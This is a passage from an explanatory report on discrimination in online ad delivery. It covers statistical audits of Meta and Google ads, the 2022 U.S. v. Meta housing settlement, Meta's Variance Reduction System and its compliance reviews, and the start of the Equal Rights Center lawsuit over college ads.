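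The result is strong evidence that the two ads reached different mixes of people, but it does not show which ad was skewed. If 55% of the available users were women, the first ad's audience matched that share and the second's included too few women. A high z also does not mean that the gap is large, because z grows with the number of viewers. Two audiences of 100,000 people each, 50.5% and 49.5% female, also give a z of about 4.5. How large a gap must be to matter in court is a separate legal question.

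The test also assumes that the two groups of viewers are independent, but the same person may see both ads. Only the platform can check how often this happens.

An audit with a small audience can miss a real skew. In one LinkedIn run, women made up 49% of the Domino's ad's viewers whose sex the team could infer and 54% of the Instacart ad's. The gap was in the expected direction, but with only 900 such viewers across both ads, z was about 1.6. LinkedIn's delivery may have had no skew, or a skew too small for the audit to detect.

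Running many tests makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. In nine tests with no real skew, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is about 37%, so LinkedIn's single significant result is weak evidence of skew. Ali and colleagues could form 55 pairs from their eleven jobs, so they used a much stricter threshold, and most of the differences remained significant.

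### When auditors have to guess race

Few states publish voter lists that include race. In other states, auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are often wrong. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, checked one common method against a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. They gave each person the label to which the method assigned a probability above 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% were neither. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% were neither.

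Errors like these make a skew look smaller. Suppose one ad reaches 8% of Black users and 12% of white users, while a comparison ad reaches 10% of both. If the auditor starts with equal numbers of Black and white users and labels them all correctly, Black users make up 40% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's. With the error rates above, and the few people of other races counted as white, the measured Black share rises to about 47% for the first ad and stays at 50% for the second. With 1,000 viewers per ad, the z-statistic for the difference drops from 4.5 to 1.5, and the real skew no longer appears statistically significant.

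Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, errors in the race labels cannot create an expected skew where none exists, but always make a real one look smaller. A platform therefore gains little by pointing to label errors after an audit has found a skew, and an audit that used poor labels and found no skew is weak evidence that none exists. The proof assumes that the platform's system responds to people's actual race. If the system responded to surnames or neighbourhoods instead, the result might not hold.

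The paper also offers a correction. The auditor uses the platform's totals and the error rates to estimate how strongly delivery favoured one group, then adjusts the number of viewers in each group. In simulations, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. The auditor must know the error rates for the particular audience, because they vary from place to place.

Ali and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem because the voters had stated their own race. But a white voter who had moved from Raleigh to Charlotte would still have counted as Black.

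### From test ads to real campaigns

Auditors choose ads that are likely to reveal a skew, so their results do not show how often ordinary job ads are skewed. Ali and colleagues say that they cannot generalise from their lumber ads to all lumber ads. They usually spent $20 a day on each campaign, and Imana and colleagues spent $50 on each ad in their job audit. Budget affects the proportion of women in an ad's audience, so a large employer that spends more might get different results. Larger audits would be expensive, since Ali and colleagues' study cost over $8,500 and the job audit close to $5,000.

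Research on real campaigns avoids artificial ads but gives weaker evidence of cause. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a state agency's Google Search ads for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. Google had no label for some users, and the study had no matched ad for comparison. Men may also have searched more often for the words that triggered the ads.

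Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed over 110,000 ads on Facebook and Instagram from the 2024 European elections. They report that, among ads not targeted by sex, populist parties' ads had a male share 6 percentage points higher than other parties' ads, after adjusting for content, competition, age targeting and country. However, their main measure is the share of men minus the share of women, so a 6-point rise means only about 3 points more men in the audience. The adjustments cover only what the researchers could measure, whereas a paired-ad audit exposes both ads to the same market without having to measure it.

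The broadest recent evidence comes from *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), which examined 181,890 experiments in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. Meta randomly assigns each user to one version, so nobody can see both. Outside auditors cannot check whether the same users see both versions.

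The authors compared the audiences on many traits, including sex, age and a numerical summary of each user's behaviour. The difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of the comparisons. For a trait that half of users have, that equals a gap between 55% and 45%. Many of these campaigns differed in targeting or budget as well as content. Among experiments with the same targeting, budget and bidding, the difference still exceeded that level in 14.4% of comparisons when the advertiser wanted conversions, and in 5% when it wanted awareness, the category that includes "reach". The authors describe the differences as intentional, because advertisers can see from them how each campaign would perform in normal use.

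There was no significant imbalance under much stricter settings, in which each version had one still image and users saw it about once. Only 20 of the advertisers' experiments met these conditions, and the researchers added one test of their own. The finding suggests Meta can deliver different ads to similar audiences if it gives its predictions less weight. But these were not pairs of job ads chosen to test for stereotypes, so the result does not show that the same settings would have removed the skew between the Domino's and Instacart ads.

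## United States v. Meta: the 2022 housing settlement

In August 2018, several months before Ali and colleagues published their paired-ad experiments, an official at HUD, the federal housing department, filed a complaint against Facebook. The Fair Housing Act lets HUD bring a complaint itself, so HUD did not need a user who could identify housing ads she had not seen. After an investigation, HUD found reasonable cause to believe Facebook had broken the law and issued a formal charge on March 28, 2019. Facebook had just settled with private groups over its targeting tools, but HUD also challenged its ad delivery.

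### HUD's charge

HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* distinguished the "eligible audience" that an advertiser defines from the "actual audience" that Facebook selects from it. HUD alleged that Facebook made this selection using people's sex and close proxies for the other protected characteristics, such as the pages people visited and where they went during the day. According to HUD, an advertiser who wanted a broad audience might not get one, and targeting a neglected group directly might not help, because Facebook's system generally did not show ads to people it rated as unlikely to respond.

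HUD also objected to Facebook's prices. A Facebook help page explained that if men were cheaper to reach than women, the system would spend more of the advertiser's budget on men. HUD held Facebook responsible for this because advertisers neither set the price for each user nor decided how to respond to it. Datta and colleagues had taken a similar view of Google's auction. But HUD's allegation that Facebook "alone" set the prices is doubtful, since rival advertisers' bids also affect what an impression costs.

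HUD's charge cited no outside research. Its four footnotes all cite Facebook's own pages, and HUD gave no source for its allegation that some housing ads reached tens of thousands of users who were nearly all men or nearly all women. A charge only opens a case, so HUD did not yet have to prove its allegations.

Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the matter, which ended the proceedings inside HUD and obliged the Justice Department to sue. The two sides agreed to postpone the deadline for the suit and negotiated for more than three years. The department filed both its complaint and the proposed settlement on June 21, 2022.

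### Three practices and two theories of liability

In the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022), government lawyers challenged three practices and alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact for each:

| Practice | Alleged disparate treatment | Alleged disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting options | Facebook created categories based on protected characteristics, encouraged advertisers to use them and was deliberately indifferent when they excluded people | Unequal chances to see housing ads, for all the protected characteristics |
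| Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences | Facebook gave the tool users' sex before 2019, and afterwards gave it data that reflected their sex | Unequal chances, at least by sex |
| Delivery algorithms | Facebook supplied data on protected characteristics, did not stop the algorithms from using it and did not correct the results | Unequal chances, at least by race |

The department added that no business necessity justified these effects. It also said that Facebook could have made money and shown relevant ads by less discriminatory means, but did not describe them.

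The evidence on targeting was the most direct. HUD's staff had used Facebook's menus to exclude women, mothers and people interested in Islam from test audiences, and Facebook had shown no warning. In early 2018 Facebook also approved housing ads that excluded parents, although it had said in November 2017 that it had dealt with the problem.

For its claims about the lookalike tools, the department relied on a December 2019 academic paper whose figures match Sapiezynski and colleagues' audit of Special Ad Audiences. The department also alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected characteristics from the data would not prevent a skew. Outsiders could not have known about this acknowledgment. Meta could have replied at trial that expecting a skew is different from acting because of users' sex.

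According to the department, Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that its delivery algorithms used race and sex as variables, and recognised that this involved disparate treatment. The department also described a feedback loop. People whom advertisers had excluded from housing ads before 2019 never had the chance to click on them, so the algorithms would underestimate their interest and keep showing them fewer housing ads after Facebook removed the menus.

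The Justice Department sued under the Fair Housing Act's bans on discriminatory advertising and on making homes unavailable. It left out HUD's claims about ad prices and unequal terms, and added a claim under section 3604(d), which forbids telling people, because of race or another listed trait, that an available home is not available. A HUD regulation extends that rule to limiting information about suitable homes, which is closer to what an ad delivery system might do.

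### The government's own test ads

The department relied mainly on its own tests. It also cited one outside experiment on ad delivery, in which housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family.

In one set of tests, the department chose two neighbouring towns in southern New York State, one more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% white. It placed over 150 ads for real, randomly selected houses in the two towns. The target audience lived nearby and included equal numbers of Black and white users who were similar in income, age and sex. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times. Ads for houses in the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and those for houses in the mostly Black town to Black users.

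The advertiser's targeting cannot explain this pattern. House prices differed between the towns, but the department had matched the users by income, and it ran further tests to rule out previously expressed interest in one of the towns as the cause. The tests also addressed segregation more directly than most academic audits do, because they examined whether Facebook steered people towards places where their own race predominated.

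The complaint describes the disparities as "substantial and highly statistically significant" but gives no percentages and doesn't explain how the department determined users' race. Meta never had to respond to the test results in court. It might have argued, for example, that competition from other advertisers had magnified the disparities.

### What Meta agreed to

Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, the company denied any wrongdoing but accepted several obligations for housing ads, a category that included mortgages, home insurance and appraisals:

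- It would stop delivering ads through Special Ad Audiences by the end of 2022, and would not offer Lookalike Audiences in their place.
- It would offer no targeting options that described a protected characteristic or appeared related to one. The government had 30 days to object to any new option, and Meta could not add a disputed one without the court's approval.
- It would develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the audience that saw an ad closer to the audience that was eligible to see it.
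- It would report on the system every four months to an independent reviewer.
- It would pay a civil penalty of $115,054.

The settlement restricts targeting options based on their names, so an interest with an innocuous name could remain available to advertisers even if nearly everyone with that interest was of the same sex.

The penalty was the legal maximum and equaled about what Facebook earned from advertising every half minute in 2021, when its ad revenue was $114.9 billion. The Justice Department had also asked for damages, but the settlement provided none for users who had missed ads.

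The settlement would have lapsed, returning both sides to their earlier legal positions, if they had not agreed on numerical targets for VRS by the end of 2022. They agreed after a short extension, and the Justice Department (2023) told the court on January 9 that its oversight would therefore run until June 27, 2026.

Meta and the government chose the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer, at Meta's expense. Guidehouse checks how Meta samples the eligible audience, estimates race, adds up impressions and calculates variance. It could ask Meta for any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes over access. If Meta missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the government could eventually ask the court to intervene.

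### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that a delivery system can produce a skew in two ways. Its predictions may be wrong about some groups, or they may accurately reflect preferences that past injustice has shaped. Better predictions would correct only the first problem. VRS compares the ad's audience with a target and changes the bids, whatever caused the gap.

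**1. Meta calculates the eligible ratio.** The *eligible audience* consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw:

**eligible ratio = ads seen by the group's eligible members ÷ ads seen by all eligible users**

If half of the eligible users are women, and in the past month each woman saw 300 ads and each man saw 200, the eligible ratio for women is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%. This baseline therefore reflects the available ad slots rather than the number of people. Imana and colleagues report in their 2025 evaluation of the system that Meta estimates the ratio from a sample, with a target of 6,000 users per ad.

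**2. Meta estimates race.** Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and zip codes. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain zip code. For someone with that surname and zip code, the odds of being Black are 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, a probability of about 67%. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so it would count this person as Black. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals, as North Carolina's voter records showed.

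**3. Meta calculates the delivery ratio.** The system calculates each group's share of the ad's impressions once enough people have seen it. Meta adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can infer an individual's sex or race from them.

**4. Meta compares the two ratios.** *Variance* is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience:

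**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

The vertical bars mean that every difference counts as positive. If the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The formula halves the sum because moving one impression from women to men narrows both gaps.

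For race, Meta uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. If their eligible ratios are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 12%, 18%, 62% and 8%, the differences add up to 24 percentage points, and the variance is half that, or 12%. The variance can be low even when a small group is completely excluded. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and receive none of the impressions, while every other group receives at least its share, the variance is only 10%.

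**5. The system adjusts bids.** Timmaraju and colleagues explain that when the housing ad enters an auction, the VRS software receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the direction of the ad's current variance, such as too few impressions for women. It then raises the bid for that user or leaves it unchanged. In the trucking company's auction, for example, raising the $2 bid for a woman by half would increase the ad's value from 5 cents to 7 cents, enough to beat a rival ad worth 6 cents.

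**6. The cycle repeats.** Meta measures the variance again as impressions accumulate, and the software keeps adjusting bids during the campaign. The engineers trained the software on past data using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for useful choices. The reward is the number of impressions for underserved groups minus the number for overserved groups. If women are underserved, for example, a batch with ten impressions for women and four for men earns a reward of six.

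VRS does not receive the individual user's sex or race. This may help Meta answer a claim that VRS itself treats people differently because of those traits. But to reduce the variance, it has to learn which patterns of behaviour are more common in an underserved group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if VRS works, its effect is the same as if it used the traits directly.

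### The compliance targets

The parties set targets for the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The requirements rose in three stages during 2023:

| Ads covered | Characteristic | Maximum variance | By April 30 | By August 31 | By December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
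| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

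By the end of 2023, 91.7% of the larger ads had to have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit for estimated race. The other 19% could exceed the limit for race by any amount. The settlement set no target for ads with fewer than 300 impressions, or for religion, disability, family status and the other characteristics in the complaint. For those, it restricted targeting but not the results of delivery.

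### Evidence of feasibility

Meta made no legal concession, but it showed that a large platform could measure skew by sex and estimated race and adjust live auctions to reduce it. Timmaraju and colleagues report that VRS significantly reduced variance in tests on Meta's real ad system, and that Meta now uses it for all US housing ads. Meta also went further than the settlement required. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that the company had extended VRS to US job and credit ads and would soon extend it to housing and job ads in Canada.

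The Variance Reduction System (VRS) that Meta built under the settlement could help plaintiffs in disparate impact cases. Even if a platform shows that its delivery system serves a legitimate purpose, a plaintiff may win by identifying a less discriminatory way to achieve that purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department had only asserted that such a way existed, but later plaintiffs can point to VRS as a working example. A platform could reply that VRS costs too much or makes ads less effective, and a smaller company might lack the surnames and zip codes that Meta uses to estimate race.

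Federal rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid, so Meta's technical papers and its voluntary use of VRS for job ads may be safer evidence than the settlement.

### Why the case sets no precedent

The federal trial court in Manhattan approved the settlement and entered a final judgment on June 27, 2022. The judgment ended the lawsuit on agreed terms without deciding whether Meta had discriminated. The Justice Department had only alleged the violation, although *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* says the department "found" it.

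Both sides told the court in the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) that it only had to check that the settlement was fair and reasonable and did not harm the public interest. They said the court should not resolve the merits and should leave policy choices to the government. According to the memorandum, Meta also disputed whether the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct.

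The settlement binds Meta but not Google or any other platform. The government gave up its housing claims over the alleged conduct, but users and fair housing groups kept theirs. If one of them sued over ad delivery, the court would have to decide for itself whether withholding an ad makes a home unavailable and whether Section 230 protects the platform.

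## Whether the Meta settlement reduced discrimination

In the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 press release on the VRS targets, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, civil rights chief Kristen Clarke promised to ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". The targets were less ambitious, allowing 19% of the larger housing ads to exceed the 10% limit on variance by estimated race. Guidehouse, the settlement's official reviewer, checked whether Meta met the targets. Academic researchers bought ads to find out how VRS affected those ads.

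### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, but the government had to consent to the choice. The Justice Department's settlement ruled out any firm that either side had already consulted on the matter, and required candidates to disclose other work for either side in the previous five years. Meta could require the reviewer to sign a contract that allowed the reviewer to share confidential information only with the government.

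Imana and colleagues report that, for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave Guidehouse a coded ad number, the ad's impressions by group, the impressions of all ads that each group in the eligible audience had received in the past 30 days, and Meta's own variance figures. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad, then calculated the percentage of ads within the limits. The table gives the results for the 10% limit from the June and October editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

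| Ads covered | Characteristic | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |

Meta also met every target for the 5% limit, and Guidehouse's percentages matched Meta's exactly. But these figures only measure how closely housing ads matched their eligible audiences while VRS was running. Measuring a reduction would also require an estimate of how closely the same ads would have matched without it.

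Guidehouse had no data on individual users to check Meta's totals against, so it invented 10 million users, each with a surname and an area, and 10,000 housing ads, and had Meta process them. Meta's software passed, as its samples had the same proportion of women as the full set (56.66%) and its count of each racial group differed from Guidehouse's by at most about 0.02%.

That test can reveal a programming error but not a wrong estimate of somebody's race, because Guidehouse applied Meta's method to the same surnames and areas and would have made the same mistakes. Such mistakes can make variance look smaller than it is. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and an ad's impressions are 40% Black, a variance of 10%. If the method mislabels one person in five in each group, it still measures the eligible audience as 50% Black but measures the ad's impressions as 44% Black,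 so the variance appears to be only 6%. The noise Meta adds for privacy may have the opposite effect, since Meta gave Guidehouse evidence that the noise raised measured variance on average.

The reviews did uncover faults. Synthetic data from Guidehouse led Meta to discover that some of the samples its software drew from the eligible audience were too small, and Meta replaced the software in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of its compliance figures because the advertisers had also labelled them as job or credit ads. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse added those ads back.

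Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It could not independently confirm that the impressions Meta reported matched what users saw. The settlement let Guidehouse request whatever it needed to verify the targets, but the targets do not cover what advertisers pay or how many people an ad reaches.

### The same ad with and without VRS

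Imana and colleagues measured the effect of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) by running copies of the same ad with and without it. They could not do this with a real housing ad, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and applies VRS to them. Instead, they used other kinds of ads and declared one copy of each to be a housing ad. They inferred from public statements by Meta and the government that this label switches VRS on. If the label also changes delivery in some other way, their comparison would include that effect.

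The researchers used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for education, one for insurance and one for financial services. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The target audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. As in earlier audits, the researchers inferred viewers' race from their location. They used three audiences for each ad and tested race and sex separately, which gave 36 pairs of campaigns.

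The two copies had separate audiences because identical ads aimed at the same people would have competed with each other. This made the comparison less controlled than an ordinary paired-ad audit, since rival advertisers might have bid differently for the two audiences. Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the test was repeated.

Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without VRS, so there was little to correct.

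The audit's weak point is its baseline, the eligible ratio, which only Meta knows. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This method assumes that VRS works as intended, which is part of what the audit was meant to test. If Black users were actually 50% of the eligible audience, VRS could have given them too few impressions every time, and the researchers would have counted the result as correct. The estimate also affects the results without VRS. An ad with a 54% Black audience has a variance of 12% against a baseline of 42%, but only 4% against a baseline of 50%.

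The researchers attribute the uneven baseline to differences in how many voters from each group Meta could match to accounts. The change is also visible without any baseline, since the hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and 43% to 44% Black with it.

The researchers then declared the hair product ad as a job ad or a credit ad, two categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended VRS. Its audience was 55% to 60% Black, closer to the result without VRS, and its variance stayed above 10%. A single ad for a hair product is limited evidence about job ads in general, but it suggests that employers and lenders may get a weaker version of VRS than landlords do. The settlement's targets do not apply to job or credit ads.

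The audit is good evidence that VRS can make an ad's audience more like those of other ads, but weaker evidence about access to housing, because none of the test ads offered a home.

### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same effect, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. A likely reason for the lower reach is that VRS raises some bids, so the budget runs out sooner. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changes their bids or what the changes cost.

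*Levelling down* means achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Suppose an ad would normally reach 600 white users and 400 Black users, once each, and the eligible audience is half white and half Black. Cutting the white audience to 400 would reduce the variance from 10% to zero, but no more Black users would see the ad. The settlement permits this because it sets no minimum number of impressions. Imana and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which fairness rules for ad delivery led to levelling down unless the rules also kept total impressions from falling.

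Tests of the hair product ad showed signs of levelling down in practice. In four of the six tests, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS, whether the groups were Black and white users or men and women. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The results come from one ad, so they show that levelling down can happen under VRS but not how often it happens to housing ads.

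Levelling down is a poor remedy for a person looking for a flat. A woman who would not have seen an ad still doesn't see it, although she is no longer at a disadvantage compared with men. If a plaintiff proposed VRS in court as a less discriminatory alternative, the audit's cost figures would help the platform object.

### What the targets allow

The settlement measures impressions, so repeated views by the same person each count. In an example from Imana and colleagues, a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, the variance is zero, yet 99% of the people who saw the ad are men. The researchers recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see an ad. They have no evidence that Meta meets its targets by repeating ads, but the official reports would not reveal it if it did.

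The targets also give equal weight to every ad above the minimum size. An ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand, so Meta could leave its largest campaigns uncorrected and still comply. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 32,900 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of those impressions. The estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do.

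In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than the wider group that included smaller ads. This is only partial evidence that Meta was not neglecting large ads, because the over-1,000 category runs from small local campaigns to very large ones, and failures among the largest would hardly affect the percentage. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for different sizes of ad, and a review of which ads miss the limits.

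In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) raises further objections based on the same audit. VRS considers race and sex separately, so it can miss discrimination against a group defined by both, such as Black women. Suppose the eligible audience is divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and an ad is shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Half the impressions go to Black people and half to women, as in the eligible audience, so the variance is zero on both measures even though no Black women see the ad.

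Ebadolahi also argues that the goal should not depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past. The eligible ratio does, because it weights users by the number of ads they recently saw. If Meta generally shows fewer ads to one group, the share of housing ads that counts as fair for that group shrinks too.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, *budget splitting*, to see whether fairer delivery had to cost more. An advertiser using this method divides the money for one ad among several campaigns, each aimed at one demographic group. The researchers gave $5 each to campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with that of a single $20 campaign that used VRS, again in 36 tests.

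Budget splitting reached more people than VRS in the great majority of tests, whether the researchers counted Black users, white users, men or women, so it cost less per person. The researchers conclude that VRS costs more because of how Meta built it, not because of the settlement's goal.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim about cost and reach. They caution that equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, because one group may cost more to reach than another. Splitting the budget could therefore reach more people in every group and still exceed the settlement's limits on variance.

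Landlords could not easily use the method, since Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by race or sex. The researchers propose that Meta apply it for them, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. That would require Meta to sort individual users by estimated race before deciding which campaign could reach them. VRS, however, does not receive any individual's race or sex, and the settlement records Meta's proposal to use such data only for aggregate measurements. If Meta assigned users to separate budgets by race, a plaintiff could more easily accuse it of disparate treatment, even if it did so to equalise access.

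Meta defends its design largely on privacy grounds. According to Guidehouse, Meta keeps no lasting record of users' race, and the noise in its totals also protects individuals. Meta keeps each eligible audience only briefly before taking a sample, because it lacks the storage to keep them all. Guidehouse considered Meta's noise, sample sizes and threshold for estimating race reasonable. Meta can also point out that the government accepted the targets. Roy Austin, then a Meta vice president, said in a statement reprinted in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* that the system followed more than a year of collaboration with the Justice Department.

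These are good reasons not to publish a list of users by race, but not to withhold the number of people reached or the cost to advertisers, which Meta could report as totals. Imana and colleagues suggest that reviewers run test ads and see internal data, such as the values that decide auctions, in a form that protects users' privacy.

### Users whose sex or race is unknown

Meta does not assign every user to a sex or race group when it calculates variance. It leaves impressions from users whose profiles do not state male or female out of the variance by sex. It does not estimate race when it cannot tell where a user lives, when the area has fewer than 100 adults, or when the ad's audience is smaller than ten people. These users can still receive housing ads, but VRS can meet its targets no matter how few they receive.

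Guidehouse tested whether these gaps could have changed its conclusion. In 1.67% of housing ads, the number of impressions counted by sex differed by more than 20% from the number counted by race. Guidehouse counted these ads, and others with a similar mismatch in their eligible audiences, as failures. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, the share that met the 10% limit for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. This supports the finding of compliance, but comparing the two counts would not reveal users who are missing from both.

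Splitting the budget makes the problem worse if every campaign targets a known group, because users without a label then see no ad. Corpus and Koenecke faced this difficulty with the state agency whose Google ads had gone disproportionately to men. Google lets advertisers target users it has labelled male or female, but not unlabelled users. They expected unlabelled users to include more non-binary people and more people who rarely use the internet, who are often poorer.

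A study in January and February 2025 tested a version of budget splitting that included unlabelled users as well as campaigns for men and women. It reduced the skew, and including the unlabelled users made the correction less expensive. This shows that an intervention can correct a skew between men and women without excluding unlabelled users. However, the study did not test VRS, and it relied on Google's own gender labels to measure success.

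The agency also wanted its ads to match the state's population. VRS would not have let it choose that target, since the system always aims for the mix of eligible users on Meta's platforms.

### After the end of oversight

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Its orders bound Meta, and the court could enforce them, only until that date. The two sides could have jointly asked the court to change the terms.

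Published reports stop well before that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. The reviews may have continued unpublished, because the settlement required one every four months but only required Guidehouse to send the results to Meta and the government. The reports and the case page don't show whether Meta still uses VRS for housing ads, has weakened it or has switched it off.

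Meta could have kept the system voluntarily, just as it voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads. But in the audit, VRS seemed to correct much less for those ads, where Meta had no binding target to meet, which is a reason for caution. An outsider could repeat the test without Meta's help by running an ad with and without the housing label and comparing the audiences.

The government released its housing claims over Meta's conduct up to June 2022 and promised not to bring related housing suits while the settlement lasted. If the settlement expired on schedule, the government could then sue over later conduct, but Meta's duty under the settlement to keep the information it had given Guidehouse would have ended on the same day.

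## Equal Rights Center v. Meta: college ads and District of Columbia law

Meta extended its Variance Reduction System (VRS) from housing ads to job and credit ads, but not to college ads. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta, alleging that the company's software steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users, even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. The Center's main evidence is an academic audit published in 2024.

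### Matching the colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) adapted their job audit, which had paired similar jobs at employers with different workforces, to pair for-profit colleges with public ones. In 2022, Black students made up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. The researchers expected a system trained on past behaviour to reproduce that difference.

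The researchers looked for four-year colleges that accept about half or more of their applicants, offer part-time degrees online, have at least 5,000 students and advertise on Meta. Low selectivity made it less likely that a skew would reflect users' qualifications, and online teaching made distance to campus less important. Three for-profit colleges and nine public ones met the criteria. The researchers ranked each group by the gap between Black and white enrolment and used the rankings to pair for-profit colleges with public ones.

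As in earlier audits, the researchers inferred viewers' race from location, using North Carolina's voter records. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, and the researchers repeated every test with the two groups' areas swapped. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget.

The first round used neutral ads, with a logo or a campus picture and the same headline about enrolling in an online degree. The second used ads that the colleges had run before. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often than white ones, and the public colleges' ads showed white faces more often, so the researchers picked one typical ad for each college. The table shows the Black share of the for-profit ad's audience minus that of the public ad's audience, in percentage points, for the original and the swapped areas.

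| For-profit college (Black share of students) | Public college (Black share of students) | Neutral ads | Real ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

Every gap was in the expected direction. Five of the six were statistically significant with neutral ads, and all six were with real ads. The results held after a correction for multiple tests.

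In a third round, the researchers advertised DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three for-profit universities on a government list of colleges that had been sued or fined over deceptive marketing. The ads for these universities also reached audiences with a larger Black share than the ads for public colleges did, and the difference was statistically significant in four of six tests. The largest gap was 8 percentage points, for DeVry.

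### What the audit leaves open

The paired ads are good evidence that Meta's system treated the two kinds of college differently. Imana and colleagues rule out competition from other advertisers as an explanation, though rival bids could have widened the gaps.

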